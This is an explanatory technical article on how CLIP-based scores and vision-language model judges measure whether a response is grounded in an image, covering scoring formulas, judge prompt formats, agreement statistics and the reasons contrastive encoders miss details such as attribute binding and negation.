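# How reliably CLIP scores and vision-language models judge whether a response is grounded in an image

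## What a grounded response is and how the two kinds of judge score it

Vision-language models (VLMs) are language models that take images as well as text as input. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about screenshots, but the models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. To measure how often this happens, or to train a model to do it less, researchers have to check each response against its image. Human checkers are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic judges, mostly of two kinds. One is a similarity score from a contrastive encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers so that a program can compute how similar they are. The other is a VLM judge, a second VLM that is given the image, the user's request and the response, and is prompted to give a verdict.

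A response is grounded if the image supports the claims the response makes about it. Content that the image contradicts or does not support is a hallucination. It helps to separate groundedness from a response's other qualities before asking how well a judge measures them, because a response can be grounded but bad, or look very good without being grounded.

### One photo, four responses

Suppose a photo shows a brown dog lying on a red sofa, with no other animal in view. A user asks for one sentence on what the dog is doing. Here are four possible responses.

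| | Response | Visual relevance | Factual accuracy | Instruction adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The dog is lying on a red sofa. | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue sofa | The dog is lying on a blue sofa. | yes | no | yes |
| Added cat | A brown dog is lying on a red sofa, its body resting on the seat cushions, while a grey cat sits beside it. | yes | no | yes |
| Off the question | The dog is brown and the sofa is red. | yes | yes | no |

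Visual relevance means that the response is about what the image shows. All four responses pass, but a sentence about planes on a runway would fail. Factual accuracy means that every claim the response makes about the image is true. Instruction adherence means that the response does what the user asked. The last response is fully grounded but useless to this user. The blue-sofa response tells the user what the dog is doing but gets a color wrong.

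Most of the claims in the added-cat response are true, so a grader who counts true claims will rate it far higher than one who requires every claim to be true. It is also the most detailed of the four responses. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, point out that common judging prompts list accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and that only accuracy requires looking at the image. A grader can assess the others from the text alone, and the added-cat response does well on those. In their example, a question asks for the name of a park, but the photo shows a park bench and not the name. One answer says the name isn't shown, while the other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench.

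The park name also shows that "grounded" means something slightly different from "true". If a response to the dog photo called the dog Rex, the name might be right, but nothing in the photo would support it.

### How a contrastive encoder produces a score

CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used a version called ViT-B/32. Its image network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs one vector of 512 numbers. The text network outputs one vector of the same length for the whole caption. The two networks work separately, so the vector for "a red sofa" is the same whatever photo comes with it. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web so that the vectors of matching pairs lie closer together than those of mismatched pairs.

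Closeness here means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (|c| |v|)

where c is the caption's vector and v the image's. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In practice, Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value, and the cosines generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4. To make the numbers easier to read they stretched that range:

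CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos, 0)

Suppose the correct response about the dog has a cosine of 0.30 and the blue-sofa response has a cosine of 0.29 (both figures are invented). Their scores are 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75 and 2.5 × 0.29 = 0.725. The correct response ranks higher, but only by 0.025 on a scale that runs from roughly zero to one. The formula sets no value above which a response counts as grounded. A correct caption for another photo could also have a cosine of 0.27 and so score lower than the false caption for this one.

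Multiplying by 2.5 rescales the scores without changing their order. This multiplier suits only ViT-B/32, since other versions of CLIP may spread their cosines differently. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the larger ViT-L/14 and scales CLIPScore from 0 to 100, so its raw values are of little use for comparison with those from the original study. A second variant, RefCLIPScore, can be used when human-written captions of the image exist. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the candidate caption and any of the human ones.

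The CLIPScore formula takes only an image and a text, not the user's instruction. If one user asks what the dog is doing and another asks what color the sofa is, "The dog is brown and the sofa is red" gets the same score both times, though it answers only the second question. CLIPScore therefore can't measure instruction adherence, however good the encoder. This hardly matters for captioning, the task Hessel and colleagues designed it for, because the instruction is always to describe the picture, but it matters a good deal for chatbots. In principle, the score can measure visual relevance, and it can measure accuracy to the extent that one vector per image preserves details such as the color of a sofa. CLIPScore is attractive because it is fast. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card.

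### How researchers prompt a vision-language judge

A VLM judge receives the instruction and any grading criteria the researcher writes. The usual judging formats come from work on text chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three, which researchers have since applied to images.

In single-answer scoring, the judge grades one response on a scale. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, built a widely used test of VLM judges and published their prompts. For scoring, they instruct the model to examine the image, act as an unbiased judge, and weigh the response's relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and granularity (level of detail). They also warn it not to favor a response for its length. The model then gives a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means the response departs from the instruction and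 fails to address the query, and 5 means it excels on every criterion. Most of the models they tested had to write an analysis before giving the score.

A rubric of this sort combines all three properties into one grade, so someone who reads "3" can't tell whether the response had a false detail or missed the question. For example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's first vision-language model, to rate from 1 to 100 how accurately a caption represented a film still. It gave "The Prince of Egypt" 92 and the false "The Prince of China" 55, and the human grader also gave the false caption 55. That is a reasonable score for a caption that is on topic but wrong, though a reader couldn't identify either trait from the number alone.

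The alternative is to ask for separate grades. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, did so in a method they named GAVIE, with two scores from 0 to 10:

| Score | Accuracy (against the image) | Relevancy (to the instruction) |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | completely accurate | completely relevant |
| 6–8 | minor errors | mostly relevant |
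| 3–5 | partly accurate | partly relevant |
| 0–2 | mostly or completely wrong | seldom relevant |

Under this rubric, the blue-sofa response should lose points only in the first column, and the off-the-question response only in the second. In GAVIE, "relevancy" means how well a response follows the instruction, not how relevant it is to the image. Papers in this field use "relevance" for both, which makes their results easy to misread.

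In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie, so it doesn't have to keep a steady standard across thousands of separate grades. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing ten models takes 45 pairings per question. The order of presentation can also sway the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two similar text answers and then swapped them, it reached the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. Zhang and colleagues also counted one win and one tie as a win.

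A pairwise verdict is also relative, so a judge comparing the blue-sofa response with the added-cat response may well prefer one even though both contain a hallucination.

Reference-guided scoring adds a correct answer to the judge's prompt. Zheng and colleagues tried it because GPT-4 often accepted wrong solutions to math problems it could solve when asked directly. With the default prompt, it passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they had it solve the problem on its own first and then added that solution to the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references particularly for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. With images, the reference is usually a human-written answer or caption, and it rarely covers everything. For example, a judge can use "The dog is lying on a red sofa" to check the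 color of the sofa, but not whether there is a cat in the image.

These formats remain standard. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still tests judges on scoring from 1 to 5 and on pairwise choice. It also tests them on ranking several responses at once, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Judges that receive only text

Some multimodal benchmarks use judges that never receive the image. In GAVIE, for example, the judge is a text-only version of GPT-4 that reads human-written captions of regions in the image, typically about 21, each with the coordinates of the region's bounding box. For images without such annotations, Liu and colleagues gave the judge a correct answer as a reference instead.

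A text-only judge can check a response only against what the annotators wrote down. If their captions mention the dog and the sofa but not a cushion, the judge cannot tell a true remark about the cushion from an invented one. Its accuracy score therefore measures consistency with a description. That may be good enough where the description is dense, and Liu and colleagues found that three human experts agreed with GAVIE on which models were best, second best and worst. But results from a text-only judge don't show how well a VLM reads an image, and "GPT-4 as judge" in a multimodal paper can refer to either kind of judge.

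### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones, and the result depends partly on which statistic they choose. Suppose people rate the four dog responses for overall quality from 1 to 5, and a judge agrees with them except that it rates the cat response far too high.

| Response | Human rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 |
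| Off the question | 3 | 3 |
| Added cat | 2 | 5 |
| Blue sofa | 1 | 1 |

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the judge's ratings and the humans' ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman correlation (ρ) does the same with ranks, so only the order of the ratings matters. Kendall's tau (τ) is the share of response pairs that the judge and the humans order the same way, minus the share they order differently. All three range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response that people prefer.

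| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] | 0.49 |
| Spearman | ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] | 0.40 |
| Kendall | τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2] | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | C / number of pairs | 67% |

In these formulas, x and y are the human's and the judge's ratings, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and n is the number of responses. d is the difference between a response's two ranks (the Spearman formula assumes no ties). C and D are the numbers of pairs ordered the same way and the opposite way, here 4 and 2. The same single mistake yields scores from 0.33 to 67% depending on the measure, so comparing figures from studies that used different measures tells us little. The guessing baseline also matters for pairwise accuracy. It is 50% when the judge must choose and about 33% when a tie is a third option.

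None of the four measures detects leniency, because all four stay the same if every one of the judge's ratings goes up by a point. *Judge Anything* (2025), a benchmark for judges of several media, reports the correlations and also mean absolute error, which does detect a uniform shift.

On coarse scales, many responses share a rating, and the two common variants of Kendall's tau, τ-b and τ-c, treat these ties differently. Hessel and colleagues found that earlier captioning papers had mixed the two. On one set of human ratings, switching from τ-b to τ-c raised the score of CIDEr, an older word-overlap metric, from 35 to 38 (they multiply τ by 100). On a different set, averaging the three human ratings of each caption, instead of entering them separately as most earlier work had, raised the score of another metric, SPICE, from 44.9 to 52.9. A gap of several points between two papers may therefore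 reflect only how they calculated the correlation.

When the verdicts are categories, such as "grounded" and "not grounded", the obvious statistic is the percentage of cases in which judge and human agree. It flatters judges when one category is common. Say that people find 90 of 100 responses grounded, and a useless judge answers "grounded" every time. The two agree on 90%. Chance-corrected agreement removes what the raters' overall habits would produce anyway:

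κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

This is Cohen's kappa, where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ is 0. Scott's pi uses the same formula but computes pₑ from the two raters' pooled answers. The pool is 95% "grounded", so pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and pi is about −0.05. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prefer pi in *Judging the Judges* because Cohen's pₑ adjusts for differences in how often each rater gives each answer, which studies of judges are partly meant to detect.

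Agreement in published results is much lower after correcting for chance. Thakur and colleagues had language models grade short trivia answers as correct or incorrect. One judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which covers judges of software agents rather than of images, the most similar pair of judges agreed on 89.4% of verdicts and the least similar on 70.4%. The gap between their kappas was wider, at 0.606 and 0.225.

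On a graded scale, plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore adds a weighted kappa for ordered verdicts, which gives larger penalties to verdicts that are further apart.

A judge can also rank models well but judge individual responses poorly. In the trivia study, a plain text search for the reference answer had a pi of just 0.64 on individual answers, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Its errors were consistent enough not to disturb the ranking. So a judge that is adequate for a leaderboard may still be a poor choice for flagging individual ungrounded responses.

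### What human raters can settle

All these measures treat the human label as the right answer, which is mostly fair for narrow questions about visible content. Hessel and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 92% human agreement on whether someone has swapped a noun in a caption for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". When three of them chose the more accurate of two captions for their own unpublished photos, agreement was 93%. Chen and colleagues had ten people check 50 verdicts by GPT-4. The ten used a decision tree to identify verdicts that contained hallucinations, and they were nearly unanimous. They also differed little on whether the verdicts were correct, but they disagreed more about the quality of GPT-4's written analysis.

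Labels of overall preference are less reliable. In the chatbot study by Zheng and colleagues, two people agreed on the better text answer 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and 63% of the time with ties included. When people saw a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. I would not give much weight to a gap of a few points between a judge and labels like these.

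Some labels do not concern the image. For Pascal-50S, a standard captioning test, raters read a human-written caption and chose which of two candidates was closer to it, without seeing the photo, so a metric that agrees with them is matching a judgment about text. Other labels come from people who are not the intended users. Hessel and colleagues also used ratings of image descriptions on Twitter, which exist for blind and low-vision users, but the raters were sighted experts who could not directly assess how useful a description would be to those users.

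A preference label does not record why the rater chose a response. A rater who picks the correct response over the one that adds a cat may have noticed that there is no cat in the image, or may just like short answers. Zou and colleagues measure a judge's bias toward richer answers by treating the human choice as correct, so human annotators have zero bias by definition. If the annotators sometimes preferred the response with the cat, a judge that rightly rejected it would lose accuracy.

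## Analyses of why contrastive encoders lose detail

CLIPScore can penalize the blue-sofa response only if the sofa's color changes the angle between CLIP's image and text vectors. That depends largely on what reduced the loss during training, and encoding details like this one reduced it very little.

### The contrastive loss

OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Within a batch, each image has one right caption, its own, and the captions of all the other images count as wrong. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, write the loss for one image as

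L = −log [ exp(I · T⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(I · T / τ) ]

Here, I is the image's vector, T⁺ is the vector of its own caption, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch, including the right one. The vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and lowering it magnifies the differences between cosines. The fraction is the right caption's share of the total. The loss is zero when that share is 1 and grows as it shrinks. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimizes the average of the two terms.

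Suppose the dog photo has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and cosines of 0.10 and 0.12 with captions about planes and soup, and τ is 0.05 (all invented figures). The three exponentials are about 403, 7 and 11, so the right caption has 96% of the total and the loss is 0.04, which leaves almost nothing to gain from further training. If the batch also includes "The dog is lying on a blue sofa", with a cosine of 0.29, that caption's exponential is about 330, so the right caption's share drops to 54% and the loss rises to 0.62. Training would push the two sofa captions apart only when both are in the batch. But a random batch of web captions will rarely include one that differs from the right caption by a single detail. Liu, Ji and colleagues say that the wrong pairs are usually so different from the right ones that the model doesn't need the details of the picture.

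The formula also makes all captions share one total, so one caption can gain only if others lose, even when several are true of the image. In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes attributes compete when an image has more than one. Their metric, built to evaluate image generators, compares "This is a photo of" an attribute with "This is a photo without" it, so each attribute gets its own yes-or-no decision. They acknowledge that CLIP handles words like "without" badly, but argue that their method needs only a meaningful difference in direction between the two prompts.

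### A bag of words

Suppose the vector for a caption were simply the sum of the vectors for its words. "Red cube, blue sphere" would then be r + c + b + s, and "blue cube, red sphere" would be b + c + r + s, which is the same vector. For any image vector v, both captions would score

v · r + v · c + v · b + v · s

A model that represents a caption as the sum of its word vectors treats the caption as a bag of words. It could still distinguish a red sofa from a blue one, because replacing "red" with "blue" changes one term of the sum. But it would give the same score to "a brown dog on a red sofa" and "a red dog on a brown sofa", because their sums are the same. Dividing by the vectors' lengths changes nothing, since the lengths are also the same.

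The sum is only an approximation, because CLIP's text network reads words in order, but it describes CLIP's matching rather well. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on images of two objects, each paired with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. Guessing would pick the correct caption 50% of the time. CLIP picked it 56% of the time for simple rendered shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time for two sets of rendered animals.

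They then tested whether the pairing of color and object was missing from the vectors or was lost only when image and text vectors were compared. They froze CLIP and trained linear classifiers, each of which had to name the color of one kind of object, such as a cube, from a single vector. On the rendered shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colors. The test pairings did not appear in training, so memorization can't explain the result.

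These figures somewhat overstate how much pairing information there is. A classifier given only the fact that a scene contains red and blue will be right half the time. When the researchers trained encoders to list attributes without pairing them with objects, the same kind of classifier still reached 66% on images and 85% on text. Accuracy on images also fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. A separate search task gives stronger evidence that the image vector contains pairing information. A classifier using that vector detected whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes, with over 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects. A bag of words would barely change when the red sphere was added, since the scene already contains red things and spheres. Matching the same images to captions did no better than chance.

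So CLIP behaves like a bag of words when it compares an image with a text, although each vector on its own records at least some of the pairings. The repair that Koishigarina and colleagues tested, LABCLIP, multiplies the text vector by a matrix A before the comparison:

score = v · (A t)

LABCLIP trains only the matrix A, using correct captions and shuffled copies of them. Accuracy on the two-object tests rose to between 94% and 97%. The gain was smaller on captions of real photos. On the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark that swaps phrases, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, or to 68% when the training captions came from a source less similar to the benchmark. LABCLIP was slightly worse than CLIP at classifying single objects. Standard CLIPScore has no such matrix, so it makes little use of the pairings in the vectors.

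### Limits of the geometry

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that if a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity represents basic image content correctly, it can't also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation, however good the training.

The proof concerns a simplified world. It has no more kinds of object than the vectors have dimensions, the kinds do not overlap, and each has one representative image and one phrase. The encoders can place every image and text wherever is best. Kang and colleagues then reason as follows:

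- The vector for an image of two objects should be close to the vectors of both and far from those of all other objects. If the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out, the best placement is in the direction of the sum, i(car) + i(ball).
- A red car should be closer to a black car than to a ball, so an attribute can shift an object's vector only slightly. The proof assumes that the shift is toward the attribute's text vector: i(red car) = (1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red), where δ is small.
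- Cars and balls are equally compatible with red, so p is the same for both. The same goes for black, with weight q.

Up to a scale factor, the image of a red car and a black ball is then

(1 − δ) [i(car) + i(ball)] + p t(red) + q t(black)

and so is the image of a black car and a red ball. This is the bag of words again, now on the image side. For negation, they derive that "not a dog" must be the exact opposite of "dog", or −t(dog). But (−t(dog)) · (−t(cat)) equals t(dog) · t(cat), so "not a dog" and "not a cat" would be no more alike than "dog" and "cat", even though both are true of a bus.

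Kang and colleagues' first condition requires only that objects in the image score higher than absent ones, but their proof uses the placement that does this best. A vector slightly off that placement could still meet the condition and also record which color goes with which object. CLIP's real vectors seem to do this, because a classifier can separate swapped scenes, which would be impossible if their vectors were identical. Kang and colleagues also conclude that re-projecting the vectors can't fix the problem, which seems to conflict with LABCLIP's results on attributes. They tested their own failed attempts to retrain CLIP or add a learned scorer on spatial relations, where the claim has better support. I would treat the proof as an explanation of why cosine matching tends toward sums, not as a hard limit.

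In one of their measurements, a photo's cosine similarity to the name of any one object in it fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the photo was only about as close to those names as images of random noise were. A true statement about one spoon in a cluttered kitchen may therefore add very little to the score.

### What captions leave out

Some details are rare in the training captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out what is obvious or unimportant to the reader. Someone captioning a photo of a dog and a cat does not add that there are no parrots. People write "a group of cats" rather than "six cats", and "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog".

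The researchers searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web captions, for words that express such details. They checked samples by hand, because a phrase like "jeans under $25" contains a spatial word but doesn't describe a position. They also tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on this collection.

| Type of detail | Estimated share of captions | OpenCLIP accuracy | Guessing |
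|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Counts | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. The counting result may be inflated because the test images originally came from the same collection.

Accuracy on negation is well below chance. Each question showed an object and four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". Three named attributes that the object did have, so only the fourth was true. A model that ignores the word "not" will prefer one of the three false captions, and the better it recognizes attributes, the worse it will do. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP, which got the negated questions right in the cases where it got the attribute itself wrong. For the dog photo, "There is no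 cat in the picture" would score about the same as "There is a cat in the picture", while the false "The dog is not on a sofa" could score well.

More data of the same kind did little to help. Across 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion captions, the error on negation stayed near 87%, and spatial and before-after questions did not improve. Counting did improve, but matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing if the fitted trend held, and the researchers acknowledge that such trends can break at larger scales. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either. When the researchers asked caption writers for all four types of detail, 52 of 100 captions contained a negation, compared with 2 of 100 under the standard instructions for COCO, a common caption dataset. They didn't train a contrastive encoder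 on captions like these, so it is unknown how much CLIP would gain.

The contrastive loss makes the shortage worse. Even when a caption includes "left of", the objects it names are usually enough to pick out the right image, so the model can ignore the phrase and still match them correctly. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) provides some evidence that this happens. It maps which parts of an image drive a match with a given text, and adding a location word to the text did not change the maps.

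### Small pictures and short texts

Other details are lost before the image reaches the encoder. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual preprocessing, which scales the image's shorter side to 224 pixels and then crops to the central square. In a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, scaling shrinks an object 100 pixels wide to about 7 pixels, less than a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel patch in ViT-B/32. Cropping removes a quarter of a 4:3 photo and 44% of a 16:9 one. If a response mentions a cat at the far left edge, the cat may be real but outside the part of the photo that CLIP receives.

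CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three or four sentences according to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026). The detailed image descriptions in the datasets used in that paper average between 131 and 174 tokens. If a program cuts a 150-token response to fit, a final sentence describing a cat that isn't in the image can't affect the score. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) proposes a variant of CLIPScore and lists the token limit among its weaknesses.

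The position of text affects matching even within the window. Lavoie and colleagues tested encoders on matching two-sentence descriptions to their images. Accuracy fell both when they put copies of "This is a photo." before the description and when they swapped its two sentences. Two responses that make the same claims in a different order can therefore get different scores.

### One vector for the whole image

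CLIP's image network computes a vector for every patch, but the score uses only one summary vector. Chew and colleagues tested what this loses with photos of a household object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. CLIP had to choose between labels naming the object, the furniture, both, or something else. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP correctly chose both in 63% of cases when the object was on the furniture, near the center of the photo, but in only 32% when the object was under or beside the furniture. Those photos may differ in more than position, so they also placed objects of a fixed size in different cells of a grid. Accuracy was again lower away from the center. In one example, they broke the summary vector down into concepts and found "dog" among them when the dog was in the middle of the photo but not when it was at the edge. Attention maps suggested that patch vectors still carried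 information about off-center objects, and that this information was lost when the network combined the vectors.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured a similar loss in bits. They define binding information as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O records which combinations of color and shape are in the scene, Z is the encoder's output, and H is uncertainty. In scenes with 18 colored shapes there were 39.9 bits of uncertainty to resolve. A classifier recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the summary vector and 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patch vectors. The encoder was DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so the percentages don't carry over to CLIP. But CLIPScore also discards the patch vectors, which Lu and colleagues name as the second main weakness of CLIP-based metrics. VLM judges generally pass the full set to the language model.

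Kang and colleagues used the discarded vectors by comparing every patch with every word and training a small network on the resulting grid of cosines. On a test of spatial relations, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7%, with chance at 25%. Part of the gain came from replacing words such as "above" with fixed codes, not from the patch vectors.

### Which limits newer encoders remove

SigLIP, a later family of encoders from Google, judges each image-caption pair separately, so pairs don't compete for a shared total. Some versions also take larger images, but at 512 pixels SigLIP still got 97% of Chew and colleagues' central cases right and only 70% of the off-center ones. Higher resolution did not consistently narrow this gap across the encoders they tested. At 336 pixels, ViTamin-L did better on off-center objects than its lower-resolution version, while EVA-02 did slightly worse. SigLIP also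 still does badly at pairing attributes with objects. Kang and colleagues measured it at 13% on a test of which color belongs to which shape, where guessing gives 25%. Its text window is 64 tokens, shorter than CLIP's. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the two sentences, its successor SigLIP 2 lost 8.5 points of accuracy, the most of the four encoders.

Long-CLIP extends CLIP's text window to fit a full paragraph, but it still depends heavily on the opening sentence, which summarizes the image in most long captions. Its accuracy at finding the right image fell by 9.7 points when Lavoie and colleagues swapped that sentence with the fourth, and by 17.1 points when they deleted it. Their model, DeBias-CLIP, trains on captions without the opening sentence and is much less sensitive to both changes.

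Retraining can also target word order. MACCO-CLIP, a model from *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), scored 21.9 points higher than CLIP on word order and 14.4 higher on relations between objects, but only 5.8 higher on matching attributes to objects.

How often these losses change a verdict depends on which mistakes real responses make, and analyzing the encoder can't show that. A response can swap the colors of two objects only if it mentions both, whereas a response that invents a cat adds the word "cat", which even a bag-of-words model can register. As Huang and colleagues point out, the probes measure what a classifier can extract from a vector, which may be more than the model itself uses.

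## How well CLIP scores track human ratings

CLIP's weaknesses matter only if they affect the captions that people want to score, which comparisons with human ratings can show.

### The original study

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with older metrics on three collections of rated captions for everyday photos. One of the older metrics, SPICE, breaks a caption into objects, attributes and relations and matches them against human-written reference captions. The figures are Kendall's tau multiplied by 100 (τ-b for Flickr8K-CF, τ-c for the others).

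| Collection | Human ratings | SPICE | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 17,000 expert ratings of 5,664 image-caption pairs, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (no errors) | 44.9 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 145,000 yes-or-no votes from a crowdsourcing site on 48,000 pairs | 24.4 | 34.4 | 36.4 |
| Composite | 12,000 ratings from 1 to 5 | 40.3 | 53.8 | 55.4 |

CLIPScore beat SPICE by a wide margin on all three datasets without using any reference captions. Its lead was smaller over the best earlier metric, ViLBERTScore-F, which uses both the image and references and scored 50.1 on Flickr8K-Expert and 52.4 on Composite.

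The researchers also tested whether CLIPScore ranks whole captioning systems as people do, using entries to a 2015 competition. CLIPScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the share of a system's captions that people found at least as good as a human's, and 0.63 with the share that passed as human-written. The test covered only 12 systems, two of which had submitted identical captions. With so few systems, even random scores can correlate well with human ratings if someone generates them several times and reports the best run. Hessel and colleagues concluded that this test had "likely outlived its utility".

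To rule out memorized images, the CLIPScore paper used 250 of the researchers' own unpublished photos, each captioned by two systems. CLIPScore chose the caption that most of the three raters preferred in 86% of cases. But the raters preferred one system's caption in 81% of cases, so always choosing that system would have matched their choice almost as often.

### Where the agreement comes from

In Pascal-50S, raters compared two candidate captions with a reference caption. The collection has 4,000 pairs in four equal groups, with 48 human judgments per pair. The table shows how often each method chose the caption most raters chose, where guessing would score 50%.

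| The two captions | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Choosing the longer caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by people, one wrong for the image | 99.3% | 98.1% | 52.3% |
| One by a person, one by a machine | 96.4% | 90.5% | 63.6% |
| Both by machines | 70.4% | 64.8% | 49.6% |
| Both by people, both correct | 56.5% | 65.1% | 51.7% |

CLIPScore's average accuracy is 80.7%. It almost always rejects a caption that is wrong for the image, but it does little better than guessing when choosing between two correct human captions. CIDEr does better on those pairs, but it has an advantage there because the raters also judged how close each caption was to a reference.

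The human labels for two correct captions are also less stable. The first version of the CLIPScore study mistakenly used a different set of judgments, with 11 per pair instead of 48. When both captions were correct and written by humans, CLIPScore was right 60.3% of the time on those judgments, and choosing the longer caption was right 65.4% of the time.

A high overall correlation can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose six captions of the dog photo receive these human ratings and metric scores (all figures are invented).

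| Caption | Human rating | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A brown dog is lying on a red sofa. | 5 | 0.70 |
| A dog is on a sofa. | 4 | 0.74 |
| A brown dog is lying on a blue sofa. | 3 | 0.73 |
| A dog and a cat are sitting on a blue sofa. | 2 | 0.71 |
| Two planes are standing on a runway. | 1 | 0.25 |
| A bowl of soup is on a table. | 1 | 0.20 |

The formula for τ-c is

τ-c = 2(C − D) / [n²(m − 1)/m]

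where C and D again count the pairs ordered correctly and incorrectly among n captions, and m is the number of different human ratings. Pairs with the same human rating don't count. The metric puts all four dog captions above both unrelated ones, which gives eight correct pairs. Among the dog captions, it gets three pairs right and three wrong. So C is 11, D is 3, and τ-c is 16 / 28.8 = 0.56. That is slightly higher than CLIPScore's result on Composite, but τ-c for the four dog captions alone is 0. Statisticians call this effect range restriction: a correlation usually shrinks when the items left to compare are all of similar quality.

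Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, measured how much this matters in real collections. They split the correlation into two parts:

τ-c = w₁ (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ τ-c(rest)

The first part measures how well the metric detects the captions with the lowest human rating. AUC is the chance that the metric scores a random higher-rated caption above a random lowest-rated one. The second part measures how well the metric ranks the higher-rated captions. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on the mix of human ratings. In the dog example, w₁ is 0.56 and the AUC is 1, so the whole correlation comes from detection.

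Captions with the lowest rating make up 58% of Flickr8K-Expert, 88% of Flickr8K-CF and 28% of Composite. Telling these captions from the rest accounted for 86%, 97% and 61%, respectively, of the best metric's correlation with human ratings on each dataset. For CLIPScore on Flickr8K-Expert, the published weights imply about 85%. This is easy to do, even without the image. On two newer collections, Zhang and colleagues used only CLIP's text vectors to compare each caption with its closest reference, and this separated captions whose single rating was the lowest from all the others with an AUC of 0.98.

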